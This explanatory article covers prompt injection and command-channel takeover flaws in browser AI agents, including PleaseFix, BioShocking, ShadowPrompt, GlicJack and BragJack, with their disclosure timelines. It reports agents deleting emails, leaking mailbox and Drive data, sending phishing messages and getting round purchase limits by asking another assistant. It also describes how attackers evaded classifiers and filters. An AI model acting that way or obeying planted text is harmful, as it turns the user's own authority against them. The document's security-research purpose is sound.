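# Prompt injection against browser-extension AI agents: how takeover flaws work, and how they are disclosed and fixed

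## What is a browser AI agent, and what counts as taking one over?

A browser agent is an AI model that can read web pages and act in a user's browser, such as by opening a site, clicking a button or sending a message. Some are extensions, which are add-on programs that a user installs in an ordinary browser and allows to read or change pages. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension. Others come as part of the browser: Google's Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge, Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Opera's Neon.

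People use browser agents for chores on websites that give software no better means of access. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* lists internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as examples, and mentions that Claude works in them with the user's existing logins. These logins make the security problem serious, because a browser agent that has been tricked can send the user's mail, while a tricked chatbot just gives the user a bad answer.

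### The agent loop

A browser agent works in a repeating cycle. Suppose a user asks it to draft replies to the morning's emails. The software captures the page in the current tab and sends it to the model with the request. The model responds with a tool call, a structured instruction to click an element, type text or open an address. The software carries out the instruction, captures the resulting page and sends it to the model. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete.

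The model sees a page somewhat differently from a person. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a threat analysis from a company that specialises in securing AI agents, Anthropic's extension can give the model a page as a structured outline that labels each button and text box, as raw text, or as a screenshot. The outline and the raw text may include things that nobody looking at the screen would notice. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) mentions invisible form fields and text in a web address or tab title. Zenity Labs also found developer tools in the extension that let the model list a tab's network requests, read the browser's error log and run scripts in the open page. The material these tools expose includes login tokens.

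After the model chooses an action, a setting called the approval mode determines whether the agent asks the user before carrying it out. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes: the user approves each action, an automatic safety check reviews each action, or actions run without any check. The automatic check is the default in the current side panel.

### Why the agent has the user's authority

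When a person signs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a small token called a session cookie. The browser attaches it to every later request to that site, so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. An agent in the same browser sends its requests with the same cookies, so the website can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, as Zenity Labs point out. They also found no setting that would sign the agent out while keeping the user signed in.

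Hiding passwords from the model does not change this. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes an optional link to the password manager 1Password, which fills in a login so that Claude never sees the password. This protects the password, but once the login has gone through, the agent can use the open session.

Anthropic's permissions guide forbids Claude, in every approval mode, to make purchases, create accounts, execute trades or complete instructions that come from emails or web content. Websites don't enforce these product rules, so a shop's server would still accept an order that Claude placed in violation of them. The rule about instructions from web content is also harder to follow than the others because it requires the model to identify whose instructions it is reading.

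An agent can instead work in a browser separate from the user's own. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes one inside the desktop app for Cowork, the company's product for handing longer tasks to Claude. This browser doesn't share the user's tabs or logins, so an outsider who hijacked the agent would not automatically find the user's mail and documents open.

### The parts of an extension

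A Chrome extension consists of several programs that deserve different amounts of trust. Content scripts run in the web pages the user visits and can read and change them. Chrome runs these scripts in what Google's *Content scripts* calls an isolated world, a private environment that the page's own scripts and other extensions cannot access. A service worker runs in the background, separate from any page, and coordinates the other parts. The user types requests and watches progress in a side panel next to the page.

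Permissions determine which browser functions the extension may use. Claude in Chrome requires fifteen, and Anthropic gives a reason for each. Many are routine, such as the one for reading the screen size. The scripting permission lets the extension read text on pages. The debugger permission matters most because Claude uses it to click, type and take screenshots. Another permission lets the extension exchange messages with Anthropic's programs on the same computer, including Claude Code, a coding tool. Claude Code works through the extension and shares the browser's login state, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*. Users can therefore give the agent orders from outside the side panel too.

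Because the parts run separately, they have to send each other messages. *Message passing*, a page in Google's Chrome documentation, describes how content scripts and the service worker exchange messages, and how an extension can accept them from other extensions and from websites whose addresses the developer has listed in advance. Google advises developers to trust content scripts less than the service worker, to assume that an attacker may have written any message from a content script, and to limit the privileged actions such a message can trigger. A forged message does little damage in an extension that looks for news feeds, but it can do more in a browser agent, where some messages carry the user's instructions.

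An agent built into the browser has more access than one that runs as an extension. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains in a 2026 analysis of Gemini in Chrome that an extension has more privileges than the web pages it works on, but the browser isolates it from other extensions and from the browser's own core. The Gemini panel is on the core's side of that boundary. Chrome lets it read local files, take screenshots, and use the camera and microphone, so an attacker who takes over the panel may reach well beyond web accounts.

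Building the agent into the browser also has an advantage, because the browser's maker can enforce limits in the browser itself. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, sets out a design in which Chrome withholds from the model any content from sites unrelated to the task. An extension's developer has to build comparable limits from whatever functions Chrome offers to extensions.

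### How Claude in Chrome reached the public

Anthropic began a pilot under the name Claude for Chrome in August 2025, with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. It opened the beta to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans on 18 December. Some press coverage, such as Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension*, dates the beta's release to December, which can make the product seem newer than it was.

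Since 12 August 2026, the side panel has been able to run as a Cowork session (Washenko, 2026, *Claude Cowork can now run in a Chrome sidebar*). The session belongs to the user's Claude account, so the user can start it in the browser and continue it on a phone. General availability followed on 26 August 2026 for every paid plan, along with automatic approval of actions that pass the safety check. According to the security company Koi, the extension has more than 3 million users.

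### The web's older rules, and the attacks on them

Browsers had to keep websites apart long before there were agents. They do this with the same-origin policy, which stops scripts on one origin from reading data on another. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* gives the example of one site's http and https addresses, which count as two origins. In an example from CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a Berkeley course text, a user has a hostile site open in one tab and Gmail in the next, and the policy stops the hostile site's scripts from reading the mail.

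Cross-site scripting (XSS) gets around the rule. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Flaw* defines XSS as an attack that plants a script in a site visitors trust. If a forum publishes a comment containing a working script, the script runs in each reader's browser under the forum's own origin.

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits a gap in the same-origin policy, which mostly restricts reading across origins and is much more lenient about sending, because a ban on sending would also ban links between sites. In a CSRF attack, a page makes the visitor's browser send an unwanted request to a site where the visitor is signed in, such as an order to the visitor's bank to transfer money. The browser adds the session cookie as usual. The bank then cannot distinguish the forged request from a real one, as OWASP's *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)* explains. Banks commonly prevent this by putting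 a secret value in their own forms, which the attacker's page cannot read.

CSRF is a case of a more general fault, the confused deputy, in which someone gets a program to use its authority for the wrong party. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. When a user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which to use for a given file.

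A browser agent fits that description closely. It holds the user's authority and reads text from people who have none. The older protections don't help much, because the browser handles the agent's actions as ordinary use. The same-origin policy doesn't stop the agent from reading one site and typing into another, because it is designed to do both. The agent loads and submits the bank's real form, so the request includes the secret value. Parker, writing for Chrome's security team, concludes that an unrestricted agent controlled by an attacker effectively bypasses Site Isolation, a basic boundary that Chrome maintains between websites.

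### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is the use of text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the ones it was meant to follow. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the model's user, such as a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads while doing a task for its user. For example, a web page might contain a passage addressed to any AI model asked to summarise the page.

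Indirect prompt injection goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Greshake, Endres and colleagues. They observed that when an application fetches documents for its model, an attacker can plant text in one of those documents without having any access to the application. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person using the model. They attributed the weakness to a blurred line between data and instructions. A conventional program keeps the two apart, but a language model receives both as text. They demonstrated attacks on their own test applications and on Bing's chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. In Microsoft's Edge browser, where a sidebar already let the chatbot read the current page, they found that text invisible to the user could influence the model.

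The 2023 sidebar could do little except chat. Before its 2025 pilot, Anthropic tested the same weakness in a model that could also click. In one test, Claude was working through an inbox when it read an email posing as a security notice that said to delete messages. It deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation. Anthropic's new safeguards stopped that particular attack, and its published attack success rates have since fallen.

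### What counts as a takeover

A takeover-class vulnerability lets an outsider make the agent act with the user's authority beyond the page where the attack began. The term is a working label, not an official severity class.

The condition about the page is needed because whoever runs a page can already do as they like with it. A shop that gets a visiting agent to click on the shop's own advertisement has cheated, but it has gained no power over the user's other affairs. The deleted emails are a borderline case, since everything happened within one mailbox, but the sender of one message has no rights over the others, so this seems to count as a takeover. Data theft also counts if the agent itself fetches the data from elsewhere and passes it on.

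An attack that only makes the agent say something false is not a takeover. Greshake and colleagues drew a similar distinction in their list of threats. They put wrong summaries, hidden sources and slanted search results under manipulated content, and attacks that gain access to the victim's systems under intrusion. The distinction depends on who performs the harmful act, not on how much harm it does. Their list also includes fraud, where the model persuades the user to hand over a password, and a convincing lie about an investment could do far more harm than a lost email. But a user can still doubt a false summary before acting on it, whereas a message the agent has already sent leaves the user no such chance.

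An outsider can take over a browser agent in two ways. The content route uses text or images that the agent reads on a page, in an email or in a document. This is indirect prompt injection against an agent that can act. The other route uses the command channel, the software path that carries the user's own instructions to the agent. Koi found a flaw of this type in Claude in Chrome that let any website send the extension prompts as if the user had written them.

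The content route and the command channel need different defences. Text on the content route reaches the model as part of a page, so a well-trained model has some chance of treating it as untrusted. An order sent through the command channel looks like the user's own, so training a model to treat web pages as untrusted gives no particular protection against it. A hole in the command channel is a software bug that a developer can in principle close by adding a missing check. Susceptibility to planted text is a property of the model, and training can reduce it, but correcting a line of code can't remove it.

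### How such flaws get reported and labelled

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and agreeing with the vendor when to publish it. A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Parker says the maximum is $20,000 for breaches of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent. A CVE is a public identifier for one software vulnerability. CVSS is a standard score for a vulnerability's severity, from 0 to 10.

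Unit 42's disclosure of a flaw in Gemini in Chrome went smoothly. Chrome lets extensions alter the Gemini website in an ordinary tab, which is harmless enough. The researchers found that an extension with basic permissions could also alter the site when Chrome loaded it inside the privileged panel, and so gain the panel's access to files, screenshots, camera and microphone. They reported this to Google on 23 October 2025. Google reproduced the problem and released a fix in early January 2026, and Unit 42 published afterwards. The flaw, CVE-2026-0628, is rated High.

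That flaw fit the system well because it affected one product, came from one missing distinction between a tab and a panel, and was fixed by one update. A model's tendency to follow planted instructions is harder to file. The same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and a new version of the model can change the odds even if nobody has fixed a specific fault.

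## How can text on a page make the agent act in the user's other accounts?

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. When a browser agent summarises a page, that sequence includes the developer's rules, the user's request and the page itself. The software can label each part, but the labels are tokens too, and they work only as far as training has made the model respond to them. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

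Engineers have fixed this flaw in other systems by separating commands from data. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, which stopped the whistling from working. Databases had a similar flaw. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a database command into a web form, and a careless site pastes it into a command of its own. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database engine then cannot interpret the text as an instruction, whatever it contains.

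Language models have no counterpart to the parameterised query. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists the usual remedies: detecting injection attempts, training the model to rank instructions above anything in the data, and marking which text is data. All of them try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. The NCSC prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", and thinks there may never be as complete a fix for prompt injection as there is for SQL injection. OpenAI, which sells browser agents, has also written that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Techlicious.

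Some researchers are trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) gives a token a different internal representation depending on which of the two it belongs to, so the same word is represented differently in an email than in the user's request. The model still has to learn what to do with that difference, so the method can make it more likely to keep instructions and data separate but can't guarantee it the way a database engine can.

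Even with perfect labels, the agent would have to follow some instructions from the page and ignore others. A user who asks it to sign up for a newsletter, for example, wants it to follow the page's directions about which box to fill in and which button to press. To choose between instructions, the agent has to judge what the user wanted, and an attacker can try to make a harmful step look like part of the signup.

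### Four zones and the flows between them

A model that follows a stranger's text does little harm if it can only talk. To work out when it can do more, the security company Trail of Bits drew up a threat model in January 2026, after testing several browser agents. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* doesn't name the products, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. The model divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones:

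- The **chat context** is the conversation and the agent's working memory.
- **Third-party servers** belong to the outside company that runs the language model.
- **Browsing origins** are the sites the user visits, each of them a zone of its own with its own private data.
- The **external network** is the rest of the internet, including pages and files that an attacker controls.

Trail of Bits then name four kinds of unwanted flow. *Injection* brings untrusted text from the external network into the chat context. *Context in* brings private data from a browsing origin into the chat context, and from there to the model company's servers. *Reverse context in* uses something in the chat context to change a browsing origin, for instance by signing the user in. *Context out* sends material from the chat context to the external network. Any tool that can make a web request can do this, because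 even an indirect request can carry data.

The agent needs each of these flows to do useful work, such as summarising a page that a stranger wrote or reading the user's mail to answer it. The harm comes from combining the flows, as Trail of Bits did in its tests.

| Flows combined | Result in the tests | Older web attack it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | The agent claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon | Reflected XSS |
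| Injection, reverse context in | The agent silently signed the user in to an account that the attacker controlled | Login CSRF |
| Injection, context out | The contents of the chat reached the attacker | Reflected XSS |
| Injection, context out, within one site | A direct message on Instagram led to a leak of contact names and message snippets | Persistent XSS |
| Injection, context in, context out | The agent fetched private data from a site where the user was signed in, then passed it to the attacker | CSRF |

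In reflected XSS, the hostile script arrives with a link and runs once, while in persistent XSS it is stored on the site, like the forum comment described earlier, and runs for every reader. Most of these parallels come from Trail of Bits. The sign-in trick has an older form, login CSRF, in which a hostile page signs the visitor in to the attacker's account and the attacker waits for the visitor to enter something private there.

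In the Moon landing example, the agent only said something untrue, so it is not a takeover. The last row is a takeover, and it is more serious than the CSRF attack it resembles. In CSRF, the attacker's page can't read the bank's reply, but an agent normally reads it and can pass it on. XSS also lets an attacker read private pages, but it normally requires a flaw in the site that holds the data, whereas hijacking an agent does not.

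To make the agent act in another account, such as by sending a message, an attacker has to get text into the agent's context ("injection") and have the agent use that context to change something on another site ("reverse context in"). The agent often also has to read private data from the account into its context ("context in"), because it needs a contact list, for example, before it can write to the people on it.

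### One hostile email, step by step

Suppose a user is signed in to a mailbox and a separate file-storage service, and asks a browser agent to summarise the morning's email. One of the messages is from an attacker.

1. The agent opens the mailbox. Private mail crosses from a browsing origin into the chat context and goes on to the model company's servers. The user asked for this, so the crossing itself is legitimate. But nothing ties the permission to the mailbox, and the agent can still open every other site where the user is signed in.

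2. The attacker's message comes in with the rest. Its text crosses from the external network into the chat context. Anyone may put text in a stranger's inbox, which gives them no right to direct the stranger's software. The absent check is one that would carry this limit along with the text, so that a sentence from an email could never count as a request from the user.

3. The agent opens the storage service and reads a file. This crosses the boundary between two browsing origins, with the chat context as the bridge. The same-origin policy would stop a script on the mail page from doing it, but it doesn't stop the agent. Nothing compared the new site with the original request, which concerned only email.

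4. The agent sends the file's contents to an address the attacker chose, so that data crosses from the chat context to the external network. No rule governed where material from the storage service could go. The agent might instead share the file with the attacker through the service's own sharing menu. The flow would then be reverse context in.

5. The agent delivers the summary. The user gets what they asked for and has no reason to look further.

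Stopping the attack at step 2 depends on a model recognising a disguised instruction. At steps 3 and 4, ordinary code can check the address of a site or recipient against a list of permitted ones, whether or not the email looks suspicious.

An attacker also doesn't need to send the agent to the second account if the agent has already been there. Agents keep a history of what they have read, and in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a later page could extract it. They had each agent do a harmless task on a mock page with private data, such as a bank or a pharmacy, then another on a mock social network, code site or web form that contained planted instructions. They counted a run as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second page. ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, including 29 of the 30 on web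 forms, where the attacker writes the whole page. Comet also leaked data with each of the three models they tried in it.

When Wang and colleagues removed the planted text, the leaks between separate pages stopped. But data still leaked without an attacker when they embedded one site's page in a frame inside another site's page. They asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser agent, to summarise everything visible and type the summary into a text box. It did what the user literally asked, and copied the embedded site's private data into the outer site every time. A browser would have stopped a script from making the same copy.

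A University of Washington team also used embedded pages. They got one site to steal information from another in Atlas, and found the conditions for similar attacks in Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet. They also warned that some agents mixed material from different sites when storing and condensing what they had read, so an instruction the agent first rejected could resurface later with no sign of its source.

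### PleaseFix

The best-known demonstrations against real products come from the security company Zenity and its research team, Zenity Labs. They call this family of attacks PleaseFix, after ClickFix, a scam that shows a person a fake error and persuades them to paste in a harmful command to fix it. In PleaseFix, the attacker tricks the agent instead of the person. Zenity describes most of the attacks as zero-click because the victim never clicks on anything the attacker sent, although the victim must still give the agent an ordinary task.

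The first case, announced on 3 March 2026, involved Perplexity's Comet. A user asked Comet to accept a calendar invitation that contained hidden instructions. According to Zenity (2026), the agent then read files on the user's computer and sent them to the researchers, while still giving the user the expected response. A second version of the attack used the password manager 1Password, which was unlocked in the same browser, to steal individual passwords or the whole account. 1Password attributed the root cause to Perplexity's browser, which Perplexity changed before Zenity published. The Decoder reported that some of the two companies' fixes were opt-in, which left the default configuration exposed.

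Perplexity's main fix was code that blocked the agent from accessing local files. Zenity Labs bypassed it twice by writing a file's address in forms the code did not recognise, and reported both bypasses.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity presented attacks on Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge and ChatGPT Atlas.

#### Claude in Chrome

The attack on Claude in Chrome closely follows the inbox example. Zenity Labs sent a hostile email to a test victim, who then asked Claude to summarise the latest messages. Claude can run scripts in the open page, and the email led it to run the researchers' code inside the signed-in Gmail session. The code copied the inbox to their server. Claude then produced the requested summary.

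Another version of the attack shared every file in the victim's Google Drive with the researchers' account, so they would have kept access to the files even after the victim changed passwords. Access to the mailbox also let the researchers take over the victim's accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai, because many services confirm a sign-in or a password reset by email. The Claude.ai account gave them access to past chats, uploaded files and connections to other services.

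How much the user had to do depended on the approval mode. With approvals off, the user only had to ask for the summary. In the mode that asks before acting, the script tool still ran without the user's approval for the site, but the Drive attack required the user to approve a plan that listed Google Drive. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview for customers, states that the attack worked even in this mode but doesn't mention the required approval. That requirement does limit the attack, though perhaps only modestly, since people tend to approve plans that look reasonable, as a plan to read email and help with Drive would.

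Zenity Labs reported the script problem on 27 December 2025 through HackerOne, a platform that handles bug reports for companies. The report was closed on 27 January 2026 as "informative", a label for reports that a company has noted but not accepted as vulnerabilities to fix. A second report, on 12 January, described the account takeovers. HackerOne closed it the next day as a duplicate of the first, and Anthropic later ruled it ineligible for its disclosure programme. When Zenity Labs published in August, it wrote that the vulnerabilities still existed.

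About three weeks later, Anthropic announced stronger safeguards along with the extension's general release. It had trained the model on more attacks and expanded the probes that scan what Claude reads for planted instructions. A new classifier also compares each action with the user's original request and blocks any that doesn't match. Step 3 of the inbox example lacked this check, though a model makes the judgment here, not a fixed rule. The announcement doesn't mention Zenity, and neither company appears to have published a retest, so it is unclear whether the email attack would still work. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that the risk "is not zero" and that a successful attack could lead to stolen data.

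#### ChatGPT Atlas

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes an attack on Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which it calls the most hardened browser the team had tested. The user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a thread on X. A comment planted in the thread led the agent to the researchers' site, which presented further tasks as steps in the signup. Zenity calls this intent collision, because the agent merges the attacker's goal and the user's request into one plan. Atlas opened WhatsApp in the browser, read the contact list and sent a phishing message to every contact from the victim's account. The damage didn't require sending any data to the attacker's server, so a defence that checked only for outgoing data would have missed it.

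Atlas had several defences. Classifiers assessed the page, checked for injected instructions and estimated whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site. The agent's standing instructions also required it to ask the user before sending a message. Each defence depended on how the request looked, so Zenity Labs got past them all by changing its appearance.

In a second attack, Atlas filled a cart on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the researchers', but it would not press the final purchase button. OpenAI had written that limit into the code, and the researchers could not get past it in a couple of days of trying. They then had Atlas ask Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order. Rufus treated the request as the customer's and completed the purchase.

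Zenity Labs reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. On 17 February OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and said it was still working on resistance to such attacks. In August, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* listed the Atlas and Claude findings as unpatched. By then OpenAI was closing Atlas. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the date the browser would stop working, and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The notice doesn't link the closure to the attacks. The Atlas findings therefore apply to a discontinued browser, and don't show how well its successors would resist the same attacks.

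#### Gemini, Edge and planted history

Zenity's overview gives much less detail about Google's and Microsoft's products. It reports that agents in Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Edge could reach services running on the user's own computer, such as developer tools and databases. Zenity used this access to take control of the machine through Comet and Gemini, and to corrupt a database through Edge. Another technique, which needed a single click by either the user or the agent, planted false entries in the browsing history that the agent later read as facts about the user. Zenity used it to make Gemini delete live servers in the victim's cloud account and to make Atlas add an outsider to a private code repository.

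CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported that some of the five companies issued fixes, while others argued that the behaviour was intended. It also said that Zenity had announced $125 million in new funding that week. Zenity profits when companies worry about agents, so its broader claims deserve caution, but its demonstrations fit what the academic teams found.

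### When the agent thinks it is playing a game

In PleaseFix the agent misjudged what the user wanted. The security company LayerX showed in June 2026 that an attacker can also mislead the agent about what its own actions mean. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, and asked six products, including Atlas, Comet and Claude in Chrome, to solve it. Once the agents had worked out that normal rules didn't apply, the last step of the game was to copy login credentials from the user's work repository on GitHub, and all six did. LayerX named the attack BioShocking, after the video game *BioShock*, whose hero is deceived about reality.

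The credentials were a harmless text file in a test account, and the user had to ask the agent to play. LayerX reported that OpenAI fixed the problem, that Perplexity closed the report and that three smaller vendors never answered. It listed Anthropic's status as "patch failed", which Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, took to mean that Anthropic had tried a fix that didn't work. Training a model to distrust this kind of game may well stop it, but a different story could still get the agent to go from a puzzle page to a private repository.

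### Is it a bug or a property of the design?

Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, said of the Comet attacks, "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." In the abstract of a later talk, *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) pointed to what each product permits, such as Comet's access to files and Claude's ability to run scripts on any site, and wrote, "These are design choices, not vulnerabilities." If the weakness is inherent, nobody can remove it, but a company can reverse a design choice.

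The evidence supports the first statement fairly well as it applies to the model. Zenity's attacks worked on products from five companies, and every model that Wang and colleagues tested leaked data in at least some settings. The NCSC reaches the same conclusion based on how language models work.

Limiting what an agent can do can reduce the harm after hostile text deceives it. The University of Washington team studied seven browser agents and found that those with fewer permissions were generally safer. The least risky, Firefox's AI Mode, was also the most limited. Wang and colleagues added an origin check to BrowserOS that asks the user before the agent writes one site's data into another. Leaks on their benchmark fell to zero with the same models, which were presumably just as easy to deceive as before. The check relies on the user to refuse, and Zenity's Drive attack also required the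 victim to approve a plan. Still, the result shows that an agent can read hostile text without having the power to move data silently between sites.

Zenity's claim is too broad, because parts of the PleaseFix attacks were also ordinary bugs. A script tool ran without the approval required for other actions, which a programmer can fix by adding a check. A filter blocked a file's address in one form but let it through in another, a kind of mistake that web developers have been correcting for decades.

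The Amazon purchase is harder to classify because OpenAI's hard-coded limit worked as written, but it only kept the agent from pressing one button. To block every way of buying, the software would have to recognise that a message to a shopping assistant can be a purchase, which again takes judgment. Hard limits work best when they block something with a fixed form, such as a file path or a site's address, and less well when an agent can get the same result by asking a person or another program.

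Zenity's argument that the finding has no patch also weakens its complaint about the reports. Bug bounty programmes exist mostly to get specific faults repaired, so a company has some excuse for filing a finding as informative when it is told there is no patch. That excuse doesn't apply to the script tool's missing approval, which Anthropic could have fixed without solving prompt injection.

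## How can a website or another extension give the agent orders as if it were the user?

An attacker on the content route has to put text where the agent will read it, wait for the user to give the agent a task, and get the model to treat the text as part of that task. An attacker can skip these steps by using the command channel, because an order sent through it reaches the model by the same path as the user's own requests and looks the same. The mistake occurs in the ordinary software that passes the order on, before the model receives it.

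### What the software checks

In the five products that the security company Forever Security studied, the agent's language model runs on the vendor's servers, while the part that sees the screen and takes actions runs in the user's browser. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) calls them the "brain" and the "body". A web page connects the two. The body of Gemini in Chrome accepts commands only from the Gemini website, and Comet's accepts them only from Perplexity's.

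An ordinary web page therefore sends instructions to a component with much more power than the page has. The component checks where a message came from before acting on it. The browser itself reports the sender's origin, so a page at another address can't simply pass as the vendor's.

Checking only a message's origin doesn't establish who wrote it or whether the user intended it. All scripts in a page share the page's origin, whether the vendor wrote them or an attacker injected them through an XSS flaw. An extension with permission to change the page can also add its own code. And a message can come from a trusted origin even if the user never typed the instruction or looked at the page.

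This is a classic confused deputy, caused by an error in ordinary code. It is also more reliable for the attacker than planted text, because a forged order that passes the origin check once will normally pass it every time.

The model can still object to an order, as it might if its real user made a strange request. Gal Weizman, the Forever Security researcher behind most of the work described below, calls the way around this "prompt forcing". The attacker reads the agent's reply and answers its objections while posing as the user. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, distinguishes this from classic prompt injection because the attacker feeds the agent complete instructions. An attacker who hides text in an email usually has to anticipate the model's objections, whereas one who controls the channel can reply to them.

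### ShadowPrompt

The clearest example is ShadowPrompt, a flaw that let any website send prompts to Claude in Chrome. Koi published it in March 2026.

The flaw began with an introductory demonstration for new users. It let Anthropic's website send the extension a task, which Claude would carry out as if the user had typed it. The extension accepted these messages from claude.ai and all its subdomains. A subdomain is an address under a site's main one, as mail.example.com is under example.com.

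The extension trusted every subdomain as much as the main site, which was riskier because Anthropic had not written all the software on them. One subdomain hosted software from Arkose Labs, which supplies CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. This software could therefore give the agent orders, although a CAPTCHA has no need to do so.

Most of Arkose's components were sound, but Koi found that an old release of one was still online and had an XSS flaw that the current release didn't have. The old component accepted messages from any website without checking the sender. It also treated text in those messages as web code instead of plain text, so a hostile message could carry a script that would run under an address that Anthropic's extension trusted.

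In ShadowPrompt, a hostile website could load the old component in an invisible frame and use it to pass a prompt to Claude. Because the attacker supplied the task, the victim only had to visit the site with an affected version of the extension installed. In Zenity's email attack on the same product, the victim had to ask Claude for a summary.

Koi demonstrated the attack by obtaining a lasting access token for a Google account, which allowed access to the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts. The researchers wrote that an attacker could also export the victim's conversations with Claude or send email in the victim's name. Their demonstration ran in the user's active tab, where an attentive person might have noticed the agent working. According to Koi, a hostile site could also have used background tabs and opened Claude's side panel if it was closed.

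The repair took 60 days and involved two companies. The dates are Koi's:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2025 | Koi reports the flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne |
| 27 December | Anthropic confirms it |
| 15 January 2026 | Anthropic releases a fix that makes the extension accept these messages only from claude.ai itself |
| 18 January | Koi verifies that its attack fails against the new version |
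| 27 January | Anthropic closes the report |
| 29 January | Anthropic reopens it, because the flaw in Arkose's component still endangers older versions of the extension |
| 3 February | Koi reports the component's flaw to Arkose |
| 4 February | Arkose confirms it |
| 6 February | Arkose finishes its initial assessment |
| 19 February | Arkose fixes the flaw, and the old component's address stops working |
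| 24 February | Koi retests everything, finds all the issues resolved, and the report closes |

The reopening matters because the January fix protected only people who had the new version. Older versions of the extension still trusted every subdomain, so their users could be protected only by removing the flaw in Arkose's component that let the hostile script in. Arkose did that 16 days after Koi told it about the problem, but Koi told Arkose 39 days after it told Anthropic. If Koi or Anthropic had reported the flaw to Arkose in December, people with older versions might have been safe about a month sooner.

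Koi praised Anthropic's security team for confirming the flaw within a day and fixing the extension within three weeks. The fix suited the flaw because requiring an exact address match removed authority the supplier didn't need, without relying on Claude to recognise an attack.

The extension still trusted any code running on claude.ai, so an attacker who could change that page would pass the exact address check. Researchers later described other command-channel flaws in Claude in Chrome, including ClaudeBleed and one that used forged clicks.

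### GlicJack and BragJack

An extension can easily change the vendor's page, and many extensions exist to alter pages. Extensions usually have more privileges than web pages but fewer than the browser itself. AI agents complicate this ranking because the vendor's page can send commands to the agent, which the extension has no right to control. By rewriting the page, the extension can command an agent that it could never address directly.

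In March 2026, Weizman publicly described the first case, GlicJack, which is the Gemini in Chrome flaw that Unit 42 reported to Google. The flaw let an extension alter the Gemini site inside Chrome's privileged panel. In September, Weizman published BragJack, which applied the same idea to Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

The malicious extension needed only two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change network traffic. Ad blockers use similar permissions, so a user would have little reason to suspect the request. With those two permissions, the extension could put its own code into the trusted page and address the agent as if it were the vendor.

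Forever Security's results, as The Hacker News reports them, varied a good deal between the five products:

| Product | Direct the agent | Read local files | Use camera and microphone | Take screenshots | Read browser profile | Read browsing history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot in Edge | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
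| Opera Neon | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

In the GlicJack attack on Chrome, the extension took over the Gemini panel and used the panel's powers itself. It gave the agent no orders, so there was no instruction for the model to refuse. GlicJack therefore fits the definition of a takeover only loosely, though the attacker did gain access to what the agent could reach. Unit 42 adds that an attacker could have shown a fake login form in the panel, which users would tend to trust because it is part of the browser.

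The researchers considered Comet the worst case, because Perplexity built the browser around its agent and gave the agent broad powers. An attacker could direct the agent and read any file on the computer.

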